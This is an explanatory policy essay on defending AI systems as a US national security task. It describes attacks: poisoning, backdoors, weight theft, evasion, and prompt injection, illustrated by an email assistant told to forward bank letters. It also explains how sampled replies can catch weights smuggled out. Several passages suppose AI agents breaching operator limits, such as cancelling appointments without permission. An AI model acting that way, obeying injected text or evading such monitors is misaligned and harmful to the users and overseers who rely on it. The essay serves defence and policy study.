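# Defending AI systems as a national security task: the case for whole-of-government action and its limits

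## Attacks on AI systems and the language of national security

AI security is the protection of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, including their data, chips and finished models. Confidentiality means that outsiders do not obtain what the owner keeps secret, integrity means that the system does what its owner intends, and availability means that it works when someone needs it. Engineers have described the security of ordinary computers in these terms for decades. Modern AI systems differ from ordinary software because they learn to recognise a face or answer a question from examples, rather than following rules that programmers wrote out. Developers run a training procedure over a large body of examples, and the procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the answers are mostly right. A person who tampers with the examples, or finds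 an input unlike any of them, can therefore make the system fail without changing its code.

Until the late 2010s, it was mostly computer scientists who worried about attacks on AI systems. Since then, American analysts and officials have begun to describe these attacks as a threat to the country and to ask several parts of government to address them together. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the kind of attack.

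### From data and chips to deployment

Developers of large models gather much of their data from the public internet, where anyone can publish. An attacker who controls part of that data can try data poisoning, which means corrupting the examples so that the model later behaves wrongly. For example, if spammers keep marking junk email as legitimate, a filter that learns from users' reports will start to let junk through. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when they targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

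Poisoning of that sort makes a model worse in ways that a tester may notice. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when the attacker supplies a trigger. For example, an office door camera that recognises staff could also open the door for anyone whose spectacles have a particular pattern on the frame. The camera would still pass every test, because the testers wouldn't know to check for the pattern. The attacker has to reach the system twice, once during training to plant the pattern and once at the door to show it. Vassilev and colleagues identify backdoors as the only attacks in the research literature that require both. Suppliers are an obvious route, though, because many organisations adapt a model that somebody else trained, along with any backdoor it contains, instead of training one from scratch.

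Training a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at the time) also takes many thousands of chips. A manufacturer could build a fault into them and exploit it later. Researchers know less about this than about other kinds of attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre includes attacks on hardware among its seven classes of attack and wants more research on them, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*.

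A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without having paid for the training. The thief may be an intruder on the network or an employee with a storage drive. The owner still has the original, so they may not notice the theft. In a distillation attack, the attacker doesn't need to break in, but sends the model a large number of questions through its normal interface and trains a second model to imitate the answers. Stolen weights also help with other attacks, because someone who has them can calculate which small change to an input will do the most damage, while an outsider has to probe the model with queries.

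Evasion attacks use that kind of small change to make a model misread an input that a human would still read correctly. In the standard example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a driverless car mistake it for a green light, as Marcus Comiter explained in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center. The detector's training photographs show stop signs in shade and at night, but none with that tape in that place, and the patterns it learns are more brittle than a person's idea of a sign. Researchers have fooled detectors with real stickers on real road signs, and face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a model without access to its internals, and that an attack developed on one model can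 transfer to another.

Language models are open to a similar attack that requires no mathematics. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the model will treat as an instruction, and either types it in directly or leaves it somewhere the model will read it. Suppose an assistant sorts a family's email, and a stranger's message includes a line telling it to send on the household's bank letters. A human secretary would see that the line came from a stranger. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's message as one stream of text, and it has trouble telling instructions from data, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, put prompt injection first on its 2025 list of risks for language models. The danger is greater with agents, which are systems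 that can act as well as answer, because an agent that follows the stranger's line forwards the letters, while a chatbot only prints a foolish reply.

An attacker may also want only to stop the system. Models run in data centres, which need power, cooling and network links, and cutting any of these can stop an AI system, as it can a bank's computers. Attackers can also use a method specific to AI, which researchers call an energy-latency attack, in which they send inputs that make the model use far more time and power than usual.

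### Learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing

Confidentiality, integrity and availability sort these attacks fairly well, though some of them belong in more than one place.

| Attack | Where it strikes | Property it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data and training | Integrity, or availability if the model becomes useless |
| Backdoor | Training, or a ready-made model from a supplier | Mainly integrity |
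| Tampering with chips | Manufacture onwards | Any of them |
| Theft of weights | Storage, at any time after training | Confidentiality |
| Distillation attack | Deployment | Confidentiality |
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity |
| Prompt injection | Deployment | Any of them |
| Disruption of data centres | Training and deployment | Availability |

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, defines the work more briefly on the page for its *Super Intelligence Security Center*, as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". ("Super Intelligence", or SI, has been the US administration's official name for all AI since September 2026.) Learning the wrong thing covers poisoning and backdoors, doing it covers evasion and most prompt injection, and revealing it covers theft and leaks. The definition fits availability least well, because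 a system that is offline does nothing, but the NSA explicitly adds availability two sentences later.

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks first by the attacker's goal. In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish availability breakdowns, integrity violations and privacy compromises. They use "privacy" to mean confidentiality, because researchers in the field already used the word for leaks of both training data and models. For generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, they add misuse, which is getting around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, for example, malware. Prompt injection appears under all four headings, so a defender can infer little about what an attacker wants from how the attacker got in. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, open for comment until 18 December, that concentrates on attacks on agents and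 indexes them separately.

The 2025 edition of the taxonomy deliberately covers only attacks that exploit the way machine learning works, and leaves attacks on the platforms around a model to ordinary cybersecurity. It therefore omits some attacks on AI systems, such as breaking into a server to copy a model's weights or cutting the power to a data centre. The NSA's definition is wider and includes theft and damage. This difference matters for the dispute over who should defend AI systems, because guarding a server room and making a model hard to fool require different people.

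### Why a patch is often not enough

Vendors can usually fix an ordinary software bug by correcting the faulty code and sending the correction to every customer. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring et al., 2023), a report on a 2022 workshop convened by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford, explains why flaws in AI models are harder to fix. These flaws arise from the interaction between the data and the training procedure, so they can't be traced to a single line of code. Removing one may require retraining the model, which is expensive and can make it worse at its ordinary tasks, and sometimes removal isn't feasible. Firms that retrain continually, or that adapt one central model for many devices, end up with many versions, and a fix for one may not work for the next. It is also uncertain what counts as a flaw, since sunglasses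 can defeat face recognition even though most people who wear them don't intend an attack.

Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that others proposed. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that got past ten methods of detecting altered inputs and another that defeated thirteen published defences. The defences that have held up best have drawbacks. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data, takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Randomised smoothing, which uses the answer a model gives most often when random noise is added to the input, has a mathematical guarantee that covers only small changes and only some inputs. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but nobody has a comparable proof for the learning algorithms in wide use.

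*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every prompt a language model's operator wants to block. Vassilev treated the guardrails as a checker that either blocks a prompt or lets it pass. He used a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem which implies that every such checker misses some truth, and applied that result to prompts. Adding a guardrail for each prompt that gets through doesn't solve the problem, because the new set is also finite and has a gap of its own.

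The proof does not show where the gap is or how long it takes to find, so defenders can still make it harder to exploit. In NIST's account, Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new holes, updating the system as they turn up, and recovering quickly, until finding the next hole takes more resources than attackers have. He also said that unknown flaws in conventional software have often taken a state's resources to find and exploit, whereas a language model accepts plain human language, which offers practically endless ways to hide a harmful request. Attackers of language models may therefore not need a state's resources.

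None of this applies to every entry in the table. A company can use familiar methods to secure a server that stores model weights or to install a second power line. The flaws that are hard to patch are the ones that let people fool a model and, to a lesser degree, corrupt it. People who accept this still disagree about how new the problem is. Comiter held that existing cybersecurity tools and policies could not solve it. Musser and colleagues thought that standard risk management could be extended to cover it, and saw no need for the time being to amend anti-hacking laws.

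If some attacks are going to succeed, much depends on AI resilience, which is the ability of AI systems, and of those who rely on them, to keep working through an attack or failure and to recover from it. *Hacking AI*, a primer that CSET published in 2020, sees more promise in the system around the model, including redundant components and people who can step in, than in the model itself. For example, a car that also checks a map for junctions does not rely entirely on one camera's reading of a sign.

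### Three problems that public debate mixes

If a hospital uses an AI agent to manage appointments, a criminal might plant a message that tricks the agent into releasing patient records. This is an attack on an AI system. The criminal might instead use a model to find a hole in the hospital's payroll software. This is an attack carried out with AI, and the problem would be much the same if the hospital used no AI. Harm can also occur without a criminal, as when staff tell the agent to clear the backlog and it cancels appointments that it had no permission to touch.

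*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency), defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent breaches limits set by its operator by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor any adversary told it to take. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident some system or information is the target. An agent that obeys an injected prompt or a planted backdoor is, in the agencies' terms, acting on instructions, so the cause is an attack. One event can still fall into both categories, since an agent acting on its own may break into another company's computers and so cause a cybersecurity incident for that company.

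Policy aimed at one of these problems does not necessarily help with the others. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) describes a White House task force discussing how to get critical sectors to report attacks carried out with AI. Such reports could help a power company protect its network, but they would contain little about whether anyone is poisoning training data or copying weights. Jailbreaks are a border case, because a person who bypasses a model's safeguards attacks one AI system to use it against somebody else. A thief may want stolen weights for the same reason.

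### How AI security became a national security question

Framing a weakness in AI systems as a national security issue means presenting it as a threat to the state, which brings in security agencies, secrecy and special powers. Political scientists call this process securitisation. People who use this framing often also call for whole-of-government action, in which several departments, such as defence, intelligence, diplomacy, commerce and law enforcement, coordinate their powers to deal with one problem. Whole-of-nation defence also gives roles to companies, universities, local authorities and the public. A person might accept the framing, agreeing that stolen weights endanger the state, and still want a single department to deal with the problem.

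Comiter's Belfer Center report is an early example of describing attacks on AI in national security terms. He warned of "significant effects on the security of the country" and asked readers to imagine a terrorist who stops a city's traffic with only electrical tape and good walking shoes. To explain how pattern-matching fails, he cited the inflatable tanks the Allies used to convince German reconnaissance that the D-Day landings would come at Calais. Despite the military language, he proposed a regulatory remedy of compliance programmes modelled on the security rules for card payments, mandatory for government and for high-risk private uses. He also acknowledged that attacks on AI might protect people from an autocratic state's surveillance. The traffic scenario was a projection, and four years later Musser and colleagues still found that attacks on machine learning had mostly happened in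 research settings.

CSET's *Hacking AI* told developers, especially those working on national security, to expect adversaries who are skilled at finding weaknesses. It also considered whether the United States should use the same techniques on other countries' systems, and concluded that the benefits often do not outweigh the drawbacks. The term "counter-AI" now covers both such attacks and the defence against them.

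The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body, then took up the theme. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, listed "adversarial AI" as one of five threats to the country. The other four were uses of AI: propaganda, harvesting personal data, faster cyberattacks and biotechnology. Putting attacks on AI in the same list probably helped to blur the distinction between those attacks and threats from the use of AI. The commissioners insisted that the threat was not hypothetical, pointing to attacks on commercial systems and to a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine learning. They wanted every agency to adopt a framework for working out how an enemy could attack its AI systems, and they wanted dedicated teams to attempt such attacks before an enemy did.

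By October 2024 the main concern had shifted from adversaries fooling AI systems to adversaries stealing them. The Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, has a section on foreign intelligence threats that focuses on theft and supply chains. Its premise is that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" American advances in AI. President Biden gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to work with the departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The committee that screens foreign investment was to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques or other proprietary insights. Together, these measures were whole-of-government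 action. The shift in emphasis is understandable, because the most valuable AI systems were now frontier models, and private companies had built most of them outside government.

President Trump replaced NSM-25 with another memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. It speeds up AI adoption in the security agencies and revokes some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. It also directs agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres behind them from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

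## The case for government-led defence of AI systems

People who want the US government to lead the defence of AI systems seldom set out their whole argument in one place. Assembled from their essays and memos, and put in its strongest form, it has five premises:

1. The loss or corruption of some AI systems would harm the nation as well as their owners.
2. Capable states have reason to attack those systems.
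3. The firms that own them spend too little on security, because they bear only part of the loss.
4. Some defences need powers that only a state holds, such as secret intelligence, vetting, prosecution, retaliation and treaties.
5. Those powers sit in different departments.

If all five premises hold, the government has reason to help defend some AI systems, and its departments have reason to do it together. The argument doesn't cover most AI systems, such as a shop's chatbot, because their failure would hardly affect the nation. Someone who rejects one of the premises may still accept a narrower conclusion, such as a subsidy with no role for intelligence agencies.

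### What the nation could lose

Heiding and Inglis (2026) make the fullest version of the argument in *America's Endangered AI*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. They say attackers have three aims. The first is to steal or corrupt intellectual property such as training data and model weights. The second is to disrupt services that run on AI, such as fraud detection, logistics and health diagnostics. The third is to make people stop trusting these systems, and especially to convince national leaders that the systems will fail in a crisis. Loss of trust is the most clearly national of these harms, since an agency that no longer trusts its tools loses the use of them even if they still work.

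Heiding and Inglis base their argument about theft on older cases. In 2004, Chinese hackers took patents and know-how from Nortel, then Canada's largest technology company. Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, and the Chinese firm Huawei moved into the market it left. In 2011, the Chinese firm Sinovel stole wind-turbine software from American Superconductor, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value. These cases are suggestive, but Nortel's bankruptcy came five years after the hack and may have had other causes, and most of American Superconductor's loss fell on its own shareholders and staff.

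*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that the theft of model weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". Figures from other supporters of government-led defence suggest a shorter period. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, says open-weight models (those anyone can download) take three months on average to catch up with the frontier. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a memo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put China seven to eight months behind. On those figures, stealing a released model would save a thief months. To gain years, a thief would have to steal unreleased models that speed up AI research itself, which The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased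 Models is a National Security Priority* identifies as the most valuable target.

Another reason to doubt the value of stolen weights is that a thief still has to pay to run them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a hypothetical case in which the computing used for training stops growing while the computing used to run models rises a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save only the training cost, which falls about fourfold a year as methods and chips improve, and a thief serving customers on a large scale would spend far more than that on running the model. This is a good objection if the thief is a commercial rival, but it is weaker if the thief wants a weapon, because, as Mahmood points out, some dangerous capabilities may need little computing, and anyone who holds the weights can easily train away the safeguards.

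In an article on counter-AI in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, a former leader of digital transformation at the CIA argues that security agencies used to worry about adversaries stealing their data and must now also worry about adversaries manipulating how machines interpret it. For example, a reconnaissance drone might mistake enemy vehicles for civilian infrastructure because they carry a certain pattern, or an adversary might alter an intelligence analysis system so that it overlooks important signs. In both cases the system seems to work normally, so its users keep relying on it. The author suggests that a country with a human-level AI that opponents could manipulate might be worse off than a country with none.

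These military examples are hypothetical, but the techniques behind them are real. Corruption is a national matter partly because so many organisations depend on so few models. In its 2026 paper *The Invisible Backbone*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) observes that a handful of providers build the models that other sectors rely on, so a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it. A hospital and a bank that chose different software suppliers might still fail together if both suppliers had adapted the same model.

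### Why a state would take the trouble

Training runs for frontier models cost close to a billion dollars and need chips that the US tries to keep from rivals through export controls. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* infers that stealing a finished American model could be far more attractive than building one. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage compares the cost of training with that of Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment and reportedly cost about a billion dollars. A state that spent that much to steal one frontier model would roughly break even compared with training its own, and a cheaper theft would save it money.

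States can get technology without hacking, and China does so in many ways. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026) describes hacking as one tool among several. A motive to steal model weights also doesn't show that anyone has stolen them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

The motive for sabotage depends more on circumstances. A state gains little by degrading a rival's logistics software in peacetime, but it could gain a great deal in a war. ARI expects an adversary in a conflict at sea to target the AI systems that support ports, logistics and troop movements. An attacker who wants to use a backdoor in wartime would have to plant it beforehand, so a government that doesn't check its models until war begins will be too late.

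### Why firms spend too little

AI companies have good commercial reasons to keep out competitors, criminals and dishonest employees. But their protection "stops at the firm's perimeter", as ARI puts it, and a theft also harms people outside the firm. Brundage adds that a company might never face consequences for a breach, because the public might never find out.

Security also slows research, which burdens companies more than paying for guards and equipment. If fewer employees can access the model weights, fewer can contribute to the work, and researchers who can't discuss one another's methods make slower progress. Brundage judged that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, which makes it very risky for any of them to slow down alone. Some companies are raising their security gradually, and others don't aim to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

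A sensible firm can turn down security that the nation should want, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a security programme costs 150 million dollars a year and cuts the yearly chance that someone steals a model from 10% to 4%. A theft would cost the firm 1 billion dollars and the nation 5 billion, including the firm's loss.

| | Firm | Nation, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one theft | $1 billion | $5 billion |
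| Expected yearly saving (6% of that loss) | $60 million | $300 million |
| Yearly cost of the programme | $150 million | $150 million |
| Net result | $90 million worse off | $150 million better off |

The firm reasonably declines. A subsidy of 90 million dollars would make it indifferent, and slightly more should persuade it. Taxpayers would get a good bargain, because 4 billion dollars of harm to others would become 6 percentage points less likely, which is worth 240 million dollars a year.

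The government could close the gap in other ways. If the law made the firm liable for the other 4 billion dollars, its expected saving would rise to 300 million and it would buy the programme without help. A mandatory standard would also get the programme built, but the firm would bear the 90 million. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), the Center for a New American Security doubts that rigid rules can keep up with the technology and prefers disclosure, liability, insurance and government purchasing. It is mainly concerned with misuse and misbehaving models. Liability suits theft less well, because the firm is itself a victim and a court can't award damages for a theft that nobody has discovered.

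Research that many firms share may be cheaper than any of these. Brundage proposes public support for chips that keep weights encrypted while a model runs, and for openly published designs that let employees use a model without being able to copy it. In the example, the firm would buy the programme without government help if shared research brought its cost below 60 million dollars.

In this example, the argument fails if a theft would do too little damage. If the programme reduces the risk of theft by 6 percentage points, it is worth 150 million dollars to the nation only if a theft would cost at least 2.5 billion in total. The total could be lower for a model that rivals will match within three months, and then the firm's refusal would be right for everybody. The case for public money is therefore strong for only a few models.

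Underinvestment is therefore an argument for a subsidy, a liability rule or a standard for those few models. A civilian regulator, a court or a research agency can provide these without intelligence agencies, as they do for pollution or unsafe cars. At least one leading developer says it would accept compulsion. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, OpenAI asks governments to require AI developers, and the firms that host and deploy models, to secure the systems they control. Self-interest could explain this as well as public spirit, because a rule that slows every competitor puts each of them at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone.

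### Powers that only a state holds

The programme in the example still leaves a 4% yearly chance of theft, or an expected national loss of 200 million dollars a year. It might also work much worse against a foreign intelligence service than against criminals. If it lowered the risk by only one percentage point, the nation would spend 150 million dollars to save 50 million, and no subsidy would be worth paying. These limits are a reason to involve security agencies, which have defences that a company can't buy at any price.

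The clearest of these is secret intelligence. A company can see who is probing its own systems, but it has no agents inside a foreign service and may not intercept that service's messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. The Cipher Brief's essay on unreleased models calls for the intelligence agencies to identify foreign efforts to target AI developers and to warn them quickly, including through classified briefings like those that operators of critical infrastructure already receive. Ewbank (2024), a former CIA deputy director, wrote that American intelligence "must now focus on counter-AI measures", which include assessing adversaries' AI capabilities and protecting American systems from compromise.

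Vetting is more contentious. An employer can check references but can't search a government's files on foreign agents. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, would require federal vetting and clearance for everyone who works on the most dangerous models. Brundage thinks a general clearance requirement is unworkable because American AI companies depend on so many non-citizens. Heiding and Inglis would offer clearances to some private employees, which would let a few people at each company read classified warnings without excluding the rest from their jobs.

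Only the state can prosecute thieves. In 2024 a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, over more than 2,000 pages of AI trade secrets. Arnold complains that such cases catch spies only after they have got in, and a conviction does not bring the secrets back. Prosecution is therefore useful mostly for deterring future thieves, and it does little to deter those who never leave China or Russia. Retaliation and treaties are meant to influence the governments behind them. Heiding and Inglis want the United States to announce in advance that it will answer large-scale theft of AI with sanctions and, if necessary, cyber operations.

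People who hold this premise sometimes ask for more than it supports. It gives the NSA a reason to warn a laboratory, but not to run the laboratory's security. Much of the counter-AI programme doesn't depend on state powers either. The former CIA leader in The Cipher Brief divides it into defensive, offensive and strategic parts. A company can do the defensive part itself by training models on adversarial examples, designing them to resist manipulation and watching for odd behaviour. It can also do the offensive part, which consists of hiring red teams to attack its own systems. The government is hard to replace only in the strategic part, which includes shared threat intelligence and international standards.

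Mahmood's proposed strategy goes beyond defence. One of its four pillars is to deny adversaries access to advanced AI, and it includes the means to track and "potentially disable" foreign projects that develop dangerous capabilities. This might make the United States safer, but it doesn't protect American models, and someone could accept all five premises and still reject it.

### Coordination without central command

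The powers needed to defend AI systems are spread across government for historical reasons that have little to do with AI. Even the modest programme in Rosen and Covino's memo involves many agencies. The NSA, alongside the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests frontier models, would offer to look for intruders at AI developers and data centres. CAISI would also work with the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to speed up technical standards for highly secure data centres. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) would track rival countries' chips, models and researchers. CISA would receive warnings and help others act on them, and the Department of Energy's laboratories would test AI defences for power plants and similar sites.

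ODNI can collect classified reports that a foreign intelligence service is interested in a certain company, while CAISI is better placed to hear from the company about its newest model. Nobody can tell whether the foreign service is after something important without both kinds of information. Rosen and Covino would have ODNI combine them and send the results to CISA and other agencies that defend networks. The Cipher Brief's essay on unreleased models warns that otherwise Chinese hackers could know more about those American models than American security officials do.

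The scattering of powers is a reason to share information, agree on who does what and avoid giving companies contradictory orders, but not to put one official in command of everything. The powers are separate partly because they conflict. For example, a company may tell an adviser about a breach that it would hide from a prosecutor. Heiding and Inglis, who want more federal action than most, warn against centralisation and "its false promise of efficiency and effectiveness". They propose an independent AI Assistance Office to support cooperation and a task force to stop agencies from working at cross-purposes on enforcement, liability and incident response. Someone still has to call the meetings, but the premises don't settle the practical question of whether that requires a lead agency.

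### Chips, wires and humans

Heiding and Inglis organise their own programme around three places where they think defenders can apply pressure, which they call "chips, wires, and humans".

Heiding and Inglis want chip manufacturers and cloud providers to be able to track export-controlled hardware. Companies including Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, are experimenting with ways to verify a chip's location, which would let an operator or regulator find a chip that has left its agreed area and shut it down. Tracking does more to keep computing power from rivals than to protect a model from attack, so they pair it with data-centre controls meant to stop sensitive model data from leaving through an unauthorised channel or in disguised traffic.

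An attacker would use a system's data connections to take out weights or training data, or to send in corrupted data. A model's size helps the defender. Brundage estimates that a model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, and almost nobody who uses a model needs to handle the file itself, so its owner can limit how much data leaves the building without getting in users' way. A thief might instead hide pieces of the weights in the millions of ordinary replies the model sends each day. To catch this, Heiding and Inglis suggest rerunning a small sample of requests on a trusted, isolated machine and comparing the results with the replies that went out. A person would then review any reply that differs from what the model should have produced.

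Checking a small sample of replies can be enough to detect tampering because the thief has to alter many of them. If the operator checks one reply in a hundred at random and always detects tampering in the replies it checks, a thief who alters 1,000 replies would escape notice about once in 23,000 attempts. Real checks would be less reliable, but the calculation explains why Heiding and Inglis expect such monitoring to be fairly cheap.

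Those measures do not stop an employee who has permission to copy the file. The remedy for human insiders is to ensure that no single person can reach or remove the most important weights. The AI developer Anthropic reportedly requires several authorised employees, each with a separate key, to approve access together. A spy service would then have to recruit or blackmail several employees at once, without any of them reporting it. Because this arrangement is expensive, Heiding and Inglis would make it a condition of federal contracts and export privileges, and would reduce the legal liability of companies that adopt it.

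Companies would carry out most of these measures themselves. The government would pay for them, reward them or require them, a role that follows from underinvestment and needs no secret powers. Heiding and Inglis add several measures that would involve the state more directly. They would place public officials in major AI laboratories, set up a regular exchange between government and the laboratories' technical staff, and have Congress designate AI as critical infrastructure.

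### How much should be binding

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, call the security of frontier laboratories a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". Most supporters of government-led defence would agree, but they disagree about how much companies should have to do.

Rosen and Covino rely mainly on voluntary arrangements. Companies could accept or decline the NSA's help in detecting threats, and would negotiate with CAISI over tests of their unreleased models. Mahmood says no major AI company can prevent a sophisticated state from stealing its technology, but also rejects the "safetyism" of earlier policies that "would have overregulated AI". The strategy is to secure the whole supply chain, though Mahmood doesn't specify whether through rules or persuasion. The phrase "whole-of-government" appears in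 the paper, but it refers to speeding up the adoption of AI. The former CIA leader is undecided about compulsory safety testing of frontier models, because private companies own them, but thinks that "some form of safety assurance is needed".

Heiding and Inglis want most cooperation to be non-binding, but they propose one binding set of security controls for frontier laboratories, covering the storage of weights, the training process and insider access. They compare it to the regulation of nuclear security and core financial infrastructure. ARI also wants enforceable standards, and would extend them to data centres and the rest of the AI infrastructure.

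Arnold proposes the most government control, though only for some models. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate ones would have to disclose and test more, and the state would enforce secrecy around their weights and new methods. The most dangerous models would come under "military-grade governance", with the government auditing data centres and classifying both the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. Arnold has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, but accepts it here because companies would otherwise have to hold off a foreign state by themselves.

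The disagreement is only partly about politics. The reluctant firm in the example would decline a request that left it 90 million dollars short. If the NSA's free help were worth that much to the firm, it would work as a subsidy, and a voluntary scheme could succeed. Rosen and Covino's approach therefore depends on how much the government is willing to give away, while Heiding and Inglis's depends on whether officials can write a minimum standard that still makes sense for the next generation of models.

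## The alternatives of industry-led security and general resilience

Some people accept that attacks on AI systems are dangerous but don't want security agencies to lead the defence. They may favour industry-led security, general resilience, or both. Under industry-led security, the companies that build and run the systems would lead, with help from the government. Supporters of general resilience care less about who attacks an AI system than about whether hospitals, banks and power grids can keep working when it fails.

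### Companies in the lead

A company's engineers know what data went into a model, which customers depend on it and what an odd reply looks like. Officials would have to learn this from the engineers, and by the time they had turned it into a rule, the company might have replaced the model. Even official guidance goes out of date quickly. NIST was consulting on a successor to its taxonomy of attacks after only twenty months.

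In *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for policymakers from the free-market R Street Institute, Fatima accepts that attacks on machine learning threaten users' data and the accuracy of medical and financial models, but warns against "excessive precaution". Fatima proposes that companies follow the voluntary guidance agencies already publish, analyse which parts of their systems an attacker could reach, and clean and monitor their training data. The government would supply frameworks and help for start-ups, which often depend on other people's data and can't afford the better defences. Fatima is fairly relaxed about attacks that require access to a model's internals, because outsiders rarely get complete access to a commercial model. That is a reasonable view of the threat from most criminals, but a state that steals the weights has complete access.

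Kertai and Castro (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, propose a larger role for government. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* argues that Washington has concentrated on securing AI systems and should urgently prepare for attacks carried out with AI. They wrote just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They want agencies and laboratories to test models together against realistic attacks, share intelligence about new techniques and keep security frameworks up to date. With little change, the same arrangements could also serve the defence of AI systems, since a joint test could try to fool a model as easily as use it for hacking.

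Kertai and Castro also ask Congress for a one-time $500 million fund of matching credits for finding and fixing flaws in critical software. Matching works best for a company that is already willing to pay much of the cost. If the government matched spending one for one, the reluctant firm in the earlier example would pay $75 million for a programme that saves it $60 million, so it would still decline.

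The government can also use its own purchases to improve security. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, an Estonian doctrine (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), points out that the state is among the largest customers in any digital economy, so its demands affect what a supplier's other customers have to pay for security. A supplier that hardens a product to win a ministry's contract can sell the same product to a hospital. But purchasing gives the government little influence over a laboratory that earns most of its money from other customers.

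### Security against speed

The main problem with letting companies lead on security is that they also compete on speed. Fatima wants developers to pursue security alongside "efficient deployment timelines", but a developer that spends another month looking for backdoors gives its competitors a month to win its customers. Brundage estimates that no leader is more than a few months ahead, so a month's delay could erase much of its lead.

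After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers studying infrastructure protection worried that a business might not pay for security if trouble could still reach it through a less careful partner. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) draws on this research and expects the same weakest-link problem with AI, because a misbehaving agent at one firm can disrupt the firms that deal with it.

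Suppose two connected firms would each lose 100 million dollars in a breach (all figures here are invented). An unprotected firm has a 20% chance each year of being breached directly. If its partner is unprotected, any firm also has a 25% chance of being breached through that partner. A second breach in the same year adds no damage. Protection costs 18 million dollars a year and stops only direct breaches. The table gives a firm's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars, including protection.

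| | Partner unprotected | Partner protected |
|---|---|---|
| Firm unprotected | 40 | 20 |
| Firm protected | 43 | 18 |

If neither firm has protection, neither wants to adopt it first, because acting alone raises its cost from 40 to 43 million. Once both have it, neither has a reason to drop it. A trade association might therefore get both firms to the better outcome, where both are protected, without any law. Jackson notes that researchers suggested collaboration between businesses as the answer after 2001. A race between laboratories is harder to settle through voluntary agreement. A laboratory that skips its security tests gains most when its rivals keep doing theirs, so each has a reason to break its promise.

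Industry leadership therefore looks more promising for the many companies that use AI than for the few that race to build it. The objection that rules quickly become outdated is still valid, but mostly for rules that prescribe a technique. A rule requiring that no single employee be able to copy a model's weights could remain useful for several generations of models.

### Failures that need no enemy

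Jackson's main argument is about accidents rather than attacks. It starts from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which argued that some technological systems will have accidents however good their safety devices are. Their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and they are so tightly connected that a fault spreads before anyone understands it. Companies are now putting AI agents into such systems, and Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to follow. For example, a purchasing agent might order thousands of a part when the factory needed one. The supplier would face much the same problem if a hacker had tricked the agent, so many of the same precautions would help against both accidents and attacks.

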